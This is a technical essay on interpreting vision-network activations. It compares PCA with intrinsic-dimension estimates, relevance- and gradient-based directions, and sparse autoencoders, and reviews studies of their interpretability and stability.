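Curvature can make the number of principal components needed to explain most of the variance much larger than the intrinsic dimension. Suppose each of 100 neurons responds only to its own narrow range of edge angles. The angle alone determines every activation, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But as the angle changes, the activation vector moves from one neuron's axis to the next, which spreads the variance almost equally along 99 directions. Explaining 90% of it therefore takes about 90 components. The later components help distinguish neighbouring angles rather than represent extra attributes, so deleting them would make the layer's encoding of angle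 less precise.

Ansuini and colleagues checked whether the estimator's bias had caused the gap by generating normally distributed data with the same covariance matrix as the activations. PCA gives the same components for both datasets, but TwoNN gave a dimension about a hundred times higher for the artificial one. The activations therefore have structure beyond their covariance, which could include clusters as well as curvature. If images of each class lie close together, an image's nearest neighbours usually belong to its own class, so TwoNN measures the dimension within a class, while PCA also counts the directions that separate the classes. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) measured curvature separately in a ResNet-18 and reports that curvature and dimensionality need not be correlated. A large gap is therefore weak evidence of strong curvature.

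In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated that a 512-number ResNet representation has an intrinsic dimension of 19. They then trained a second network to compress the 512 numbers into 19, which lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 83.4% to 77.0%. Most of the information about class thus fits into 19 numbers, but the compression was nonlinear, so these numbers are not coordinates along 19 fixed directions.

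### A dispute over the estimates

In most of the networks that Ansuini and colleagues tested, the estimated dimension rose in early layers, then fell towards the output. Among 14 classifiers, those with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94. Many later researchers found the same rise and fall and interpreted it as the network expanding its representation and then compressing it.

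*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true dimension cannot rise in this way. The proof applies to any Lipschitz layer, meaning one that never stretches the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor L. Convolutions, ReLU and pooling all qualify. Such a layer can bend or fold a line, for example, but cannot make it fill a plane. It maps every point within a distance r of an activation vector to a point within Lr of that vector's output. The ball of radius Lr around the output therefore holds at least as large a share of the images as the ball of radius r around the input. The speed at which this share falls as the radius shrinks defines the dimension, and the share cannot fall faster at the output than at the input.

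The rise in the estimates must therefore come from something else. In simulations by Schulte and Rügamer, TwoNN also underestimated high dimensions, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. According to *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), stretching a surface by multiplying one coordinate by a large factor can also reduce the measured dimension to one, even though its true dimension is unchanged. This happens because, with a limited number of images, the nearest neighbours on a long, thin sheet lie almost in a line.

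These objections undermine the rise and fall as a measure of dimension, but not the test with normally distributed data. That test applied the same estimator to two datasets with the same covariance, and it required only that the two estimates differ. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) gives layer-by-layer curves a similarly modest interpretation, using them to study the geometry of activations and the estimator's sensitivity to calibration.

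### A few components suffice in the later blocks of ResNet-18

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) measured how classification depends on the number of components. They used a ResNet-18 with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and recorded the output of each of its eight residual blocks. For many values of d, they projected the standardized activations onto the first d principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the result. One took a vote among the ten nearest training images. Another chose the class with the nearest mean. The third was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with flat boundaries.

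From the fifth block onward, all three classifiers came close to the network's own accuracy with one to ten components. From the sixth, two or three components were enough for 90% of the best accuracy. In the later blocks, the components that gave this accuracy explained only 20 to 40% of the variance, so keeping 90% of the variance would have retained far more components than the classifiers needed.

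In the earlier blocks, by contrast, the nearest-neighbour classifier performed best with about 100 components and got worse with more, while the nearest-mean classifier levelled off at about the same point. The SVM kept improving until it had all the components. Harley and colleagues conclude that the low-variance components in these blocks contain useful information, not just noise.

The plateau in the nearest-mean classifier's accuracy is weak evidence about the discarded components. To choose between two classes with means m₁ and m₂, the classifier uses only the coordinate along m₁ − m₂. The differences between ten means span at most nine dimensions, so nine directions are enough to determine every decision, even in a layer with thousands of neurons. Once the leading components cover those nine directions, adding more cannot change the classifier's decisions. The SVM is not restricted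 to these directions, so it is the better test of whether small components carry information about class.

### Neural collapse

Harley and colleagues attribute the results in the late blocks to neural collapse. As training continues, the activations for images of one class gather around their class mean, and the network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean. Researchers first described this in a network's last layer, and later work found partial versions in earlier layers. In this ResNet-18, the three classifiers agree from the fifth block onward, which suggests that the collapse happens between the fourth and fifth blocks.

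The covariance matrix shows why collapse makes a few components sufficient. It is the sum of two parts,

C = C_within + C_between,

where C_within describes how images differ from their class means and C_between describes how the class means differ from one another. In a complete collapse, C_within is zero. With ten classes, at most nine components then have any variance, however wide the layer is.

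Two or three components can be enough to classify images even if the network relies equally on nine. Suppose the ten class means are equally far from one another. The variance among them is then the same along nine directions, so two directions hold 22% of it and three hold 33%, in line with the 20 to 40% that Harley and colleagues measured. The ten means become ten points when projected onto a plane, and a classifier can tell the classes apart if the images cluster tightly enough around each point. The network's final layer could still use all nine directions, which keep the classes farther apart and so leave more room for error.

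The study therefore shows how much information a few components contain, but not which components the network uses. Each simple classifier learned from the projected activations and could adapt to the loss of the other components, while the network's later blocks never received the projected activations. Standardizing the activations may also have changed the ranking of the components.

### Equal use with unequal variance

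Two attributes that a network has learned equally well may account for very different shares of the variance. Suppose a layer represents two yes-or-no attributes along perpendicular directions, with coordinates of ±3 for one and ±1 for the other. The next layer can multiply the first by 1/3 and the second by 1, so both produce an output of ±1. The attributes then have the same influence, although one accounts for 90% of the variance and the other for 10%.

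Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that training alone produces such differences. They gave a small fully connected network 32 binary inputs and trained it to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including for new inputs.

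The easy feature nevertheless dominated the last hidden layer. A later article, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that it accounted for over 50% of the variance, compared with about 5% for the hard feature. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot could conclude that the network had learned a single simple rule.

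Removing components confirmed that the low-variance ones mattered. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature did not improve until they kept at least four. When they dropped the leading components instead, accuracy held up longer on the hard feature than on the easy one.

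They also tested whether the directions they had identified causally affected the network's outputs. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations with and without it and added a multiple of this difference to the layer's activations. Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed only the network's answers about that feature. Moving them along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed only the answers about the hard feature, and a smaller move was enough. The outputs were therefore more sensitive to a given change in activation along the low-variance direction.

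### Where the imbalance comes from

One cause is that the network learns the easy feature first, and that feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has mastered it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but didn't close it. Features present in only 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of the examples, although the network learned both kinds perfectly.

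The other main cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Each way needs different intermediate results, which can account for variance that measuring only the final answer misses. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every possible combination of the relevant inputs. With this measure, and with the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared.

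The 2024 study also included networks trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. In convolutional networks without residual connections, colour accounted for the most variance at the last pooling layer. In residual networks, shape did, although colour was still the easiest attribute to learn. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both types of network. This imbalance in variance is therefore common, but researchers cannot correct for it with a single rule, such as assuming that simple features always take up too much variance.

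Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge an objection to calling this a bias. An easy and a hard feature require different computations, and the difference in variance may accurately reflect that. This difference would still mislead anyone who judges a component's importance to the output by its rank.

Variance can also influence what a network later comes to use. The 2024 study trained new classifiers on the finished representation, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A high-variance feature gives a new layer a stronger signal to learn from, so training may align variance with use, even if the two need not match. The study also cites work on ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex ones still contributed. The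 equal importance of the two features in the artificial task may therefore be unusual.

Chen and Bonner found that components with more variance usually recurred more often in other networks. If most networks represent simple features strongly, part of this agreement may reflect which features are easy to learn. Two networks could therefore share their leading components but solve the harder parts of a task differently.

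### Structure that the later layers ignore

Activations also contain patterns that no later layer uses, some of which come from the images. If brightness varies a great deal between photographs, the early activations will vary with it, even if the classifier gives the same answer for bright and dark pictures. PCA finds such a pattern because it exists in the data, whether or not the network has learned to use it.

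Untrained networks show how large this contribution can be. Ansuini and colleagues counted the components needed for 90% of the variance in each layer of VGG16 and found a qualitatively similar profile when the weights were random. The untrained networks that Chen and Bonner tested also shared some components. Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy can therefore help identify components that depend little on learning, but a trained network may still use a pattern that existed before training.

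Other unused patterns are by-products of the computation. A layer can compute the absolute value of a number x with two ReLU neurons, one for x and one for −x, whose outputs the next layer adds. For x = 2, 1, −1 and −2, the activation vectors are (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), which form the same L-shape as in the earlier ReLU example. PC1 is the difference between the neurons, which equals x and holds 91% of the variance. Their sum, |x|, lies along PC2 and holds the remaining 9%. The calculation needs both neurons, so the activations vary mostly along PC1 even though the next layer discards it.

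Some interpretability researchers conclude from such cases that studying one layer's activations alone tends to reveal features of the activations rather than the features the network computes with. This criticism applies to single neurons and sparse dictionaries as well as PCA. Others reply that the activations contain everything the later layers receive from the image, so they are a reasonable place to start. They add that a set of directions people can understand is valuable even if the network divides the same information differently.

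A more practical approach is to move the activations along a component and see whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the component matters to the network. This test separates brightness that the classifier uses from brightness that it ignores, but it doesn't identify the exact direction. In the two-neuron example, moving one unit along neuron 1's axis changes a₁ − a₂ by 1, while moving one unit along PC2 changes it by about 1.41. Both moves change the output, even though seven-eighths of the variance along neuron 1's axis comes from the ignored sum when the components have variances of 7 and 1. Finding the direction that matters most requires information from the later layers.

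### Components chosen by relevance

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which finds the directions that contribute most to a class score instead of those along which activations vary most. For each image, PRCA uses the activation vector a and a context vector c, which describes how the score responds to each activation. In the simplest version, c is the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes as each activation increases.

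The relevance of a unit vector u for one image is (u · a)(u · c), the activation along u times the response along u. PRCA maximises the average relevance over many images. The solutions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

E[acᵀ + caᵀ],

where E denotes the average. If c equals a, the method reduces to PCA without centring. If the score doesn't respond to a direction, that direction has no relevance, however much the activations vary along it.

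PRCA favours directions with large average activations as well as a large influence on the output, as the two-neuron example shows. For y = a₁ − a₂, the gradient is always (1, −1), which is at −45 degrees to the first neuron's axis, and the mean activation vector is (5, 2). The average relevance is highest along the direction halfway between these two vectors, at about −12 degrees. It is 5.3 along this first direction and −2.3 along the second, and these add up to the average output, 3.

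To test the method, Chormai and colleagues selected one direction per class and made a heat map of the pixels that contributed to the class score through it. They then removed patches of the image, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the score. A faster fall gives a lower result in the table and means that the heat map identified patches that mattered more to the score.

| Direction used | VGG16, ImageNet | NFNet-F0, ImageNet | ResNet-18, Places365 |
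|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| Uncentred PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| None (whole layer) | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

PRCA gave the best single direction in every case. In NFNet-F0, a more recent convolutional network, the first PCA direction did worse than a random one, so it carried little of the evidence for the class. In ResNet-18, PCA did almost as well as PRCA, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

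In VGG16, projecting onto the PRCA direction even gave better results than using the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the projection removes inhibitory signals, which lower the class score and hide weaker evidence for the class. The relevance of −2.3 in the two-neuron example is one such signal.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PCA, which researchers usually apply to centred activations. Without centring, the first direction mostly follows the mean activation vector, so the table does not show how the true PC1 would perform. The test also evaluates heat maps, which is less direct than removing a direction from the layer and measuring the network's accuracy.

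### PCA of gradients

A simpler option is to collect the gradient g of an output for every image and find the eigenvectors of E[ggᵀ]. In the two-neuron example, the gradient is always (1, −1), so the leading eigenvector is the direction that the next layer reads. For the absolute-value layer, the gradient is always (1, 1), the direction of |x| that PCA of the activations ranked last. Centring the gradients would be a mistake here, because subtracting the average from a constant gradient leaves zero.

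Gradients have the opposite weakness to variances, because they don't measure how much the activations change. Suppose a third neuron feeds into the output with a weight of 100, but no image activates it. The gradient of y = a₁ − a₂ + 100a₃ points almost entirely along the third neuron's axis, although that neuron never affects the output. Multiplying a component's variance by the average squared gradient along it, λᵢ E[(g · vᵢ)²], corrects both errors. The product is zero for the sum of the first two neurons, which the output doesn't use, and for the third neuron, which never varies.

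This product is exact only for a linear readout. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a classifier that already assigns a probability near 1 to "husky" may barely respond to small changes even in features it depends on. The result also depends on which output is chosen. A network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 gradients for each image, and a direction that separates two breeds of dog may have no effect on the score for "sports car".

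### Tests by removal

Removing a component from the network measures its effect without assuming linearity. Results so far are mixed. Ablations by Dey and colleagues show that AlexNet depends on at least some of its high-variance directions, while DINOv3 barely relied on the few very active channels that can dominate its components.

How a researcher removes a component also affects the result. Setting its coordinate to the mean keeps the activations near their usual range. Projecting the component out of the uncentred activations also removes the mean along that direction, which acts like a change of bias in the next layer. In the two-neuron example, removing PC2 with its mean would set y to 0 for every image instead of 3. If a ReLU or a decision threshold followed, this shift could cause errors unrelated to variation along PC2.

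The choice of test images matters just as much. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier experiments on transformers in which keeping only the leading components of some internal vectors preserved correct behaviour on familiar data but not on harder test sets. They suggest that the harder cases may depend on complex features with little variance. Removing low-variance components from an image classifier's activations could likewise cause errors on unusual photographs, even if it seems harmless on ordinary ones.

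## Superposition, sparse dictionaries and the limits of orthogonal directions, 2022 to 2026

PCA returns at most as many directions as a layer has neurons, all at right angles to one another. Both limits matter if a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout, although researchers haven't agreed on a definition.

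### More features than neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each along its own direction. The directions therefore cannot all be orthogonal, and most neurons must contribute to several features.

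*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why a layer might have room for more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones can grow exponentially with n. In 512 dimensions, for example, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.04. Because the directions are not exactly orthogonal, one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any one image.

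Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon.

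The ReLU is essential to this result. *The Persian Rug* (2024), a mathematical study of a similar model, notes that the best solutions of the purely linear version are directly related to PCA. The experiments show that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far the findings generalise to real networks. Nobody knows how many features an image classifier has.

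### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons without a ReLU, so that activations can be negative, and represents three features along the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2),

which are 120 degrees apart. Every image contains exactly one feature, always at strength 1, and the three are equally common. The activation vectors then lie at three points around a mean of zero, and their covariance matrix is

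C = (d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ)/3 = [[1/2, 0], [0, 1/2]].

The variance is 1/2 in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axis. Even if it happened to return d₁ as PC1, PC2 would be (0, 1), and features 2 and 3 would project onto it with opposite signs. No pair of orthogonal axes can align with more than one of the three directions.

Unequal frequencies give PCA a preferred axis but don't solve the problem. If half the images contained feature 1 and a quarter contained each of the other two features, the variance would be 0.56 along d₁ and 0.38 at right angles to it. PC1 would match feature 1, but PC2 would still combine the other two.

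A sparse method searches for a set of directions that can describe each activation vector using as few of them as possible. Here it can find d₁, d₂ and d₃, because every activation vector is a positive multiple of exactly one of them. It uses information about the shape of the data that the covariance matrix leaves out. Standard ICA would return at most two directions for this layer.

A network can read the features by taking the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and applying a ReLU. An image with only feature 1 gives (1, −1/2, −1/2), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). But an image with features 1 and 2 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0) after the ReLU, so both appear at half strength. With all three features present, the vectors cancel and every dot product is zero. Recovery therefore depends on features rarely occurring together.

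### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular as tools for studying language models, and researchers then applied them to vision models, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) recounts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns an activation vector a into a code z with m entries, usually many more than the layer has neurons:

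z = σ(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc),

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU and the two b terms are learned offsets. A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

â = W_dec z + b_pre.

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, and each entry of z says how much of one direction to add. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

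where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest entries.

For the three-feature layer, an SAE can use d₁, d₂ and d₃ as both the columns of W_dec and the rows of W_enc, with both offsets set to zero. An image with feature 1 then has the code (1, 0, 0), from which the decoder rebuilds the image's activation vector exactly.

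The penalty makes the coefficients in this solution slightly too small. For one active feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the SAE's coefficient is 0.95 instead of 1. Doubling the length of a dictionary vector and halving its coefficient also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the length of the vectors.

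SAEs and PCA are closely related. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, notes that PCA minimises the reconstruction error if the encoder and decoder are linear. This applies when the code has fewer entries than the layer has neurons. An SAE, by contrast, has a nonlinear encoder, a larger dictionary and a limit on how many entries are active.

### What an SAE gives up and gains

Two people who run PCA on the same activations get the same components, apart from sign flips and ties in variance. An SAE has no closed-form solution. Its dictionary depends on the random starting weights, the dictionary size and the sparsity setting (λ or K), and training may not reach the best solution. According to *PhysSAE* (2026), infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity.

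Dictionary entries also have no natural order. With PCA, a researcher who has studied ten components can add an eleventh without changing the first ten. Enlarging an SAE means retraining it, which may change every entry. Researchers can sort the entries by how often they are active, but they can't tell from that order how well the first ten together reconstruct the layer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can describe activations more accurately than PCA with the same number of coefficients. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the methods on nine language models, using the first principal component plus 64 coefficients for each piece of text. In GPT-2, the next 64 principal components left 54% of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing the 64 largest components separately for each piece of text reduced this to 36%, and a standard SAE reduced it to 14%. The SAE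 had the lowest error in all nine models.

The version of PCA that chooses its components for each activation is the fairer comparison, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also chooses which dictionary entries to use. But an SAE usually has a much larger dictionary, which accounts for some of its advantage. A small reconstruction error also doesn't mean that people can understand the directions.

### An automated comparison that included PCA

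*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, compared PCA with ICA, NMF, a small SAE and K-means in an early, 256-channel layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. K-means divides the activation vectors into K clusters and uses the centre of each as a direction.

They scored each direction with their interpretability index, using the five images that most activated that direction. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the activations both produce in another trained network. K-means scored higher than PCA, ICA, NMF and the individual neurons. It also scored higher than the best SAE, averaging −0.0159 against −0.0188, although the units are arbitrary and the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The SAE still scored higher than the neurons.

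K-means may have had an advantage on this test. Images near the centre of a cluster have similar activations in every channel, while images at one end of a principal component may be similar only along that component. A score based on image similarity therefore favours a method that groups similar activations, even if the network uses the principal components more.

Klindt and colleagues checked their similarity measure against existing judgements by people deciding which of two images activated a neuron. In early layers, it predicted people's choices with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers. The human data covered only neurons, so the check doesn't show that the measure works as well for principal components or clusters.

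The clusters scored better than the neurons even in untrained networks. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the images and the architecture, and a high score alone doesn't show that a direction represents something the network has learned.

Another test suggests why PCA may miss interpretable directions. Klindt and colleagues added the standardized activations of every pair of neurons. Most sums scored lower on interpretability than the better of their two neurons, but a good fraction scored higher, including some sums of uncorrelated neurons. PCA combines neurons according to their covariances, so it can easily miss these pairs.

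### People judging neurons and dictionary elements

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison with human participants in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a direction and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

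Colin and colleagues built their dictionary with NMF rather than an SAE, and they did not test PCA. For each of 80 neurons per network, they collected the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They applied NMF to the whole layer's activations for these images to get ten directions, then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. Each tested direction therefore had a matching neuron.

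In an early version of the task, if the contrasting images all showed monkeys, participants could reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the direction represented. The second and third experiments reduced this problem by using contrasting images from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Network | Categories matched | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
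| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary did better each time, and in ResNet50 the gap grew when the shortcut was harder to use. In both networks, accuracy with the dictionary rose in deeper layers, but accuracy with neurons had no reliable trend.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the images that activate a direction can look coherent even if the network does not use that direction. To measure use, Colin and colleagues estimated how strongly each direction affected the class score from its activation and the gradient. Dictionary directions affected the score about as much as their matching neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

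The experiments don't show which property of the dictionary helped. It could be sparsity, the constraint against negative values or the combination of several neurons, which PCA also provides. Running PCA on the same 300 images would be a good control. Dey and colleagues found that participants ordered rows of images more accurately for components than for neurons, but their task was different, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

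The study also measured how closely dictionary directions lined up with single neurons. On a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (a single neuron), the average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. The preprint concludes that ResNet50 has more superposition. The abstract of the journal version by Colin and colleagues (2026) more cautiously describes the result as consistent with "potentially more superposed representations". This caution is justified because a layer can spread a few features over many neurons without having more features than neurons.

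### SAE features in six vision transformers

Some of the same researchers later found another problem with the two-image task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Apparently they could still rule out wrong answers from the contrasting images. If this is easier for dictionary directions than for neurons, it could explain part of the gap in the earlier experiments.

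The new study replaced this task with two others. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that activated a feature, with heat maps showing where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

The features came from TopK SAEs trained on the last layer of each of six transformers. Each SAE had 3,840 or 7,680 entries, of which 38 could be active for any patch. In the table, a click score of 50 is chance level. "Variance explained" is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

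| Model | Training | Click score | Variance explained | Features found again with a second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 72% | 80.4% |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 71% | 64.6% |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 73% | 50.1% |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 82% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 90% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 80% | 83.7% |

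ViT-B scored higher than the four models of similar size trained without class labels. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the scores. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91, but six models are too few to separate this explanation from others.

DINOv2 produces very clean PCA colour maps, but people were worse at locating its SAE features than those of any other model. They were still most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features. Matching parts can share a colour in a PCA map even when not every direction in a dictionary is easy to recognise.

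*Capability ≠ Interpretability* did not compare SAE features with principal components or neurons, so it doesn't show that SAEs provide better directions than either. The ranking of the models may also depend on which directions are used. In the earlier experiments, ResNet50 did better than VGG16 with dictionary directions, but the two networks did not differ significantly with neurons.

### Measures that disagree

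Studies with hundreds of people are expensive, so researchers often judge SAEs by automatic metrics. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether these metrics agree. They trained three kinds of SAE on three vision transformers and three image datasets, and calculated seven metrics for each of the 27 combinations.

One measure was an automated interpretability score, adapted from work on language models. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 × 4 grid over an image. A language model takes the captions and the feature's activations for five images and produces an explanation of what the feature represents. Given only this explanation and the captions of ten more images, it then predicts the feature's activation in each square. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

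Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score with 16 people, who performed a similar task for two features. Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. In a separate check, shuffling the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the content of the images.

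Of the 21 pairs of measures, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. The sparser SAEs had directions that were more alike, although theory suggests that a good dictionary is both sparse and nearly orthogonal. None of the three pairs involved the automated score, so a good result for reconstruction or sparsity is weak evidence that people will understand the features.

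PCA illustrates the same problem, although it was not among the methods tested. With all components kept, it reconstructs every activation vector perfectly and its directions are exactly orthogonal, so it would score perfectly on both measures even if none of its components had a clear meaning.

Two of the three SAE versions in this study were not very sparse. Each dictionary had 12,288 entries, of which the ReLU version used about 6,100 for a typical patch and the TopK version about 2,400. The activation vectors had only 384 or 768 numbers, so PCA could reproduce any of them exactly with at most that many coefficients. The third version, which adds the best-matching directions one at a time, used only 100 entries. Its automated score averaged 0.35, compared with 0.26 for ReLU and 0.08 for TopK. The low TopK scores may therefore be weak evidence about the much sparser TopK SAEs in the human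 study.

The 27 combinations have only three levels of sparsity, one for each kind of SAE, so any correlation with sparsity may reflect another difference between the kinds.

The formula for one measure, the monosemanticity score, may explain some of the disagreement. It multiplies the similarity of each pair of images by the feature's activations for both images, scaled from 0 to 1, and averages over all pairs. The score therefore penalises rare features, however clear they are. A feature that is fully active for 10% of the images and zero for the rest can score at most about 0.01, even if the images that activate it are identical.

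### Features that change with the random seed

An SAE's dictionary can also change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. For the six transformers, between 50.1% and 83.7% of the features had a match in a second dictionary. The definition of a match was loose, since it required only a cosine similarity above 0.5, which allows two directions to be almost 60 degrees apart.

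Excluding features without a match changed a model's click score by at most 3.3 points, so people could locate features about equally well whether or not the features were reproducible. A feature that people understand may still come from only one of several ways to divide up the same activations.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on activations from the language model GPT-2 learn the same features when only the seed changes. Across 96 SAEs, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones.

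Individual unstable features seldom reappeared, but together they occupied a similar subspace in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. This subspace had fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable features.

Suppose the activation vectors in the three-feature example were spread evenly around a circle instead of lying at three points. An SAE with three directions, 120 degrees apart, would have the same error at every rotation, so training with two different seeds can give dictionaries rotated by up to 60 degrees from each other. Both dictionaries still span the plane of the circle. PCA has the same ambiguity, because the variance is equal in every direction in that plane.

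Archetypal SAEs, designed for vision models, aim to make dictionaries more stable by restricting each direction to mixtures of typical activation vectors. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the published comparisons started both training runs from the same cluster centres. The dictionaries were identical before training, so their similarity afterwards is not evidence that the method makes different runs produce similar dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the instability to the encoder and decoder having separate weights, and reports better agreement between seeds when training aligns the two.

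### Whether dictionaries have replaced PCA

The case for preferring dictionaries to PCA is strongest when the aim is to name individual features. Superposition gives a theoretical reason for this preference, and direct comparisons also support it. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, an earlier study of a small language model found that SAE features mixed fewer unrelated meanings than PCA or ICA directions, particularly in early layers. In vision, K-means scored higher than PCA in ResNet50, and ICA recovered attributes in InceptionV1's early layers that PCA missed, but neither method is an SAE.

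The human studies of dictionaries described here support the claim that dictionaries are easier to understand than neurons. None of them included PCA, so they don't show that dictionaries have superseded it in vision. In a direct test, the same participants would see neurons, principal components and SAE features from the same layer, matched for their effect on the output. The test would also need SAEs trained from several seeds, because a single dictionary might be unusually easy or hard to understand.

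PCA also remains a useful baseline, even when researchers expect a dictionary to do better. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a particle physics study, an SAE had separate features for clean and auxiliary detector activity, while PC10 combined the two in one direction. The SAE gave the more detailed description, but because PCA had also found the structure, the researchers could be more confident that it was present in the activations and not an artefact of the SAE.

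PCA is often the simpler choice for finding a subspace. If the plane with the three features lies within a layer of 512 channels, and the variance in every other direction is only 0.01, then PC1 and PC2 span the plane, although neither needs to match a feature. A sparse method then has only two dimensions to search. This works only if the features of interest have enough variance. Keeping only the leading components would discard a feature like the hard one in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, and it wouldn't help if features filled the whole space.

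PCA is also better for measuring how widely activations spread, because variances along orthogonal directions add up to the total. In the three-feature example, the total variance is 1, but the variance along each feature's direction is 1/2. These add up to 1.5 because the directions are not orthogonal, so some of the variance is counted more than once.
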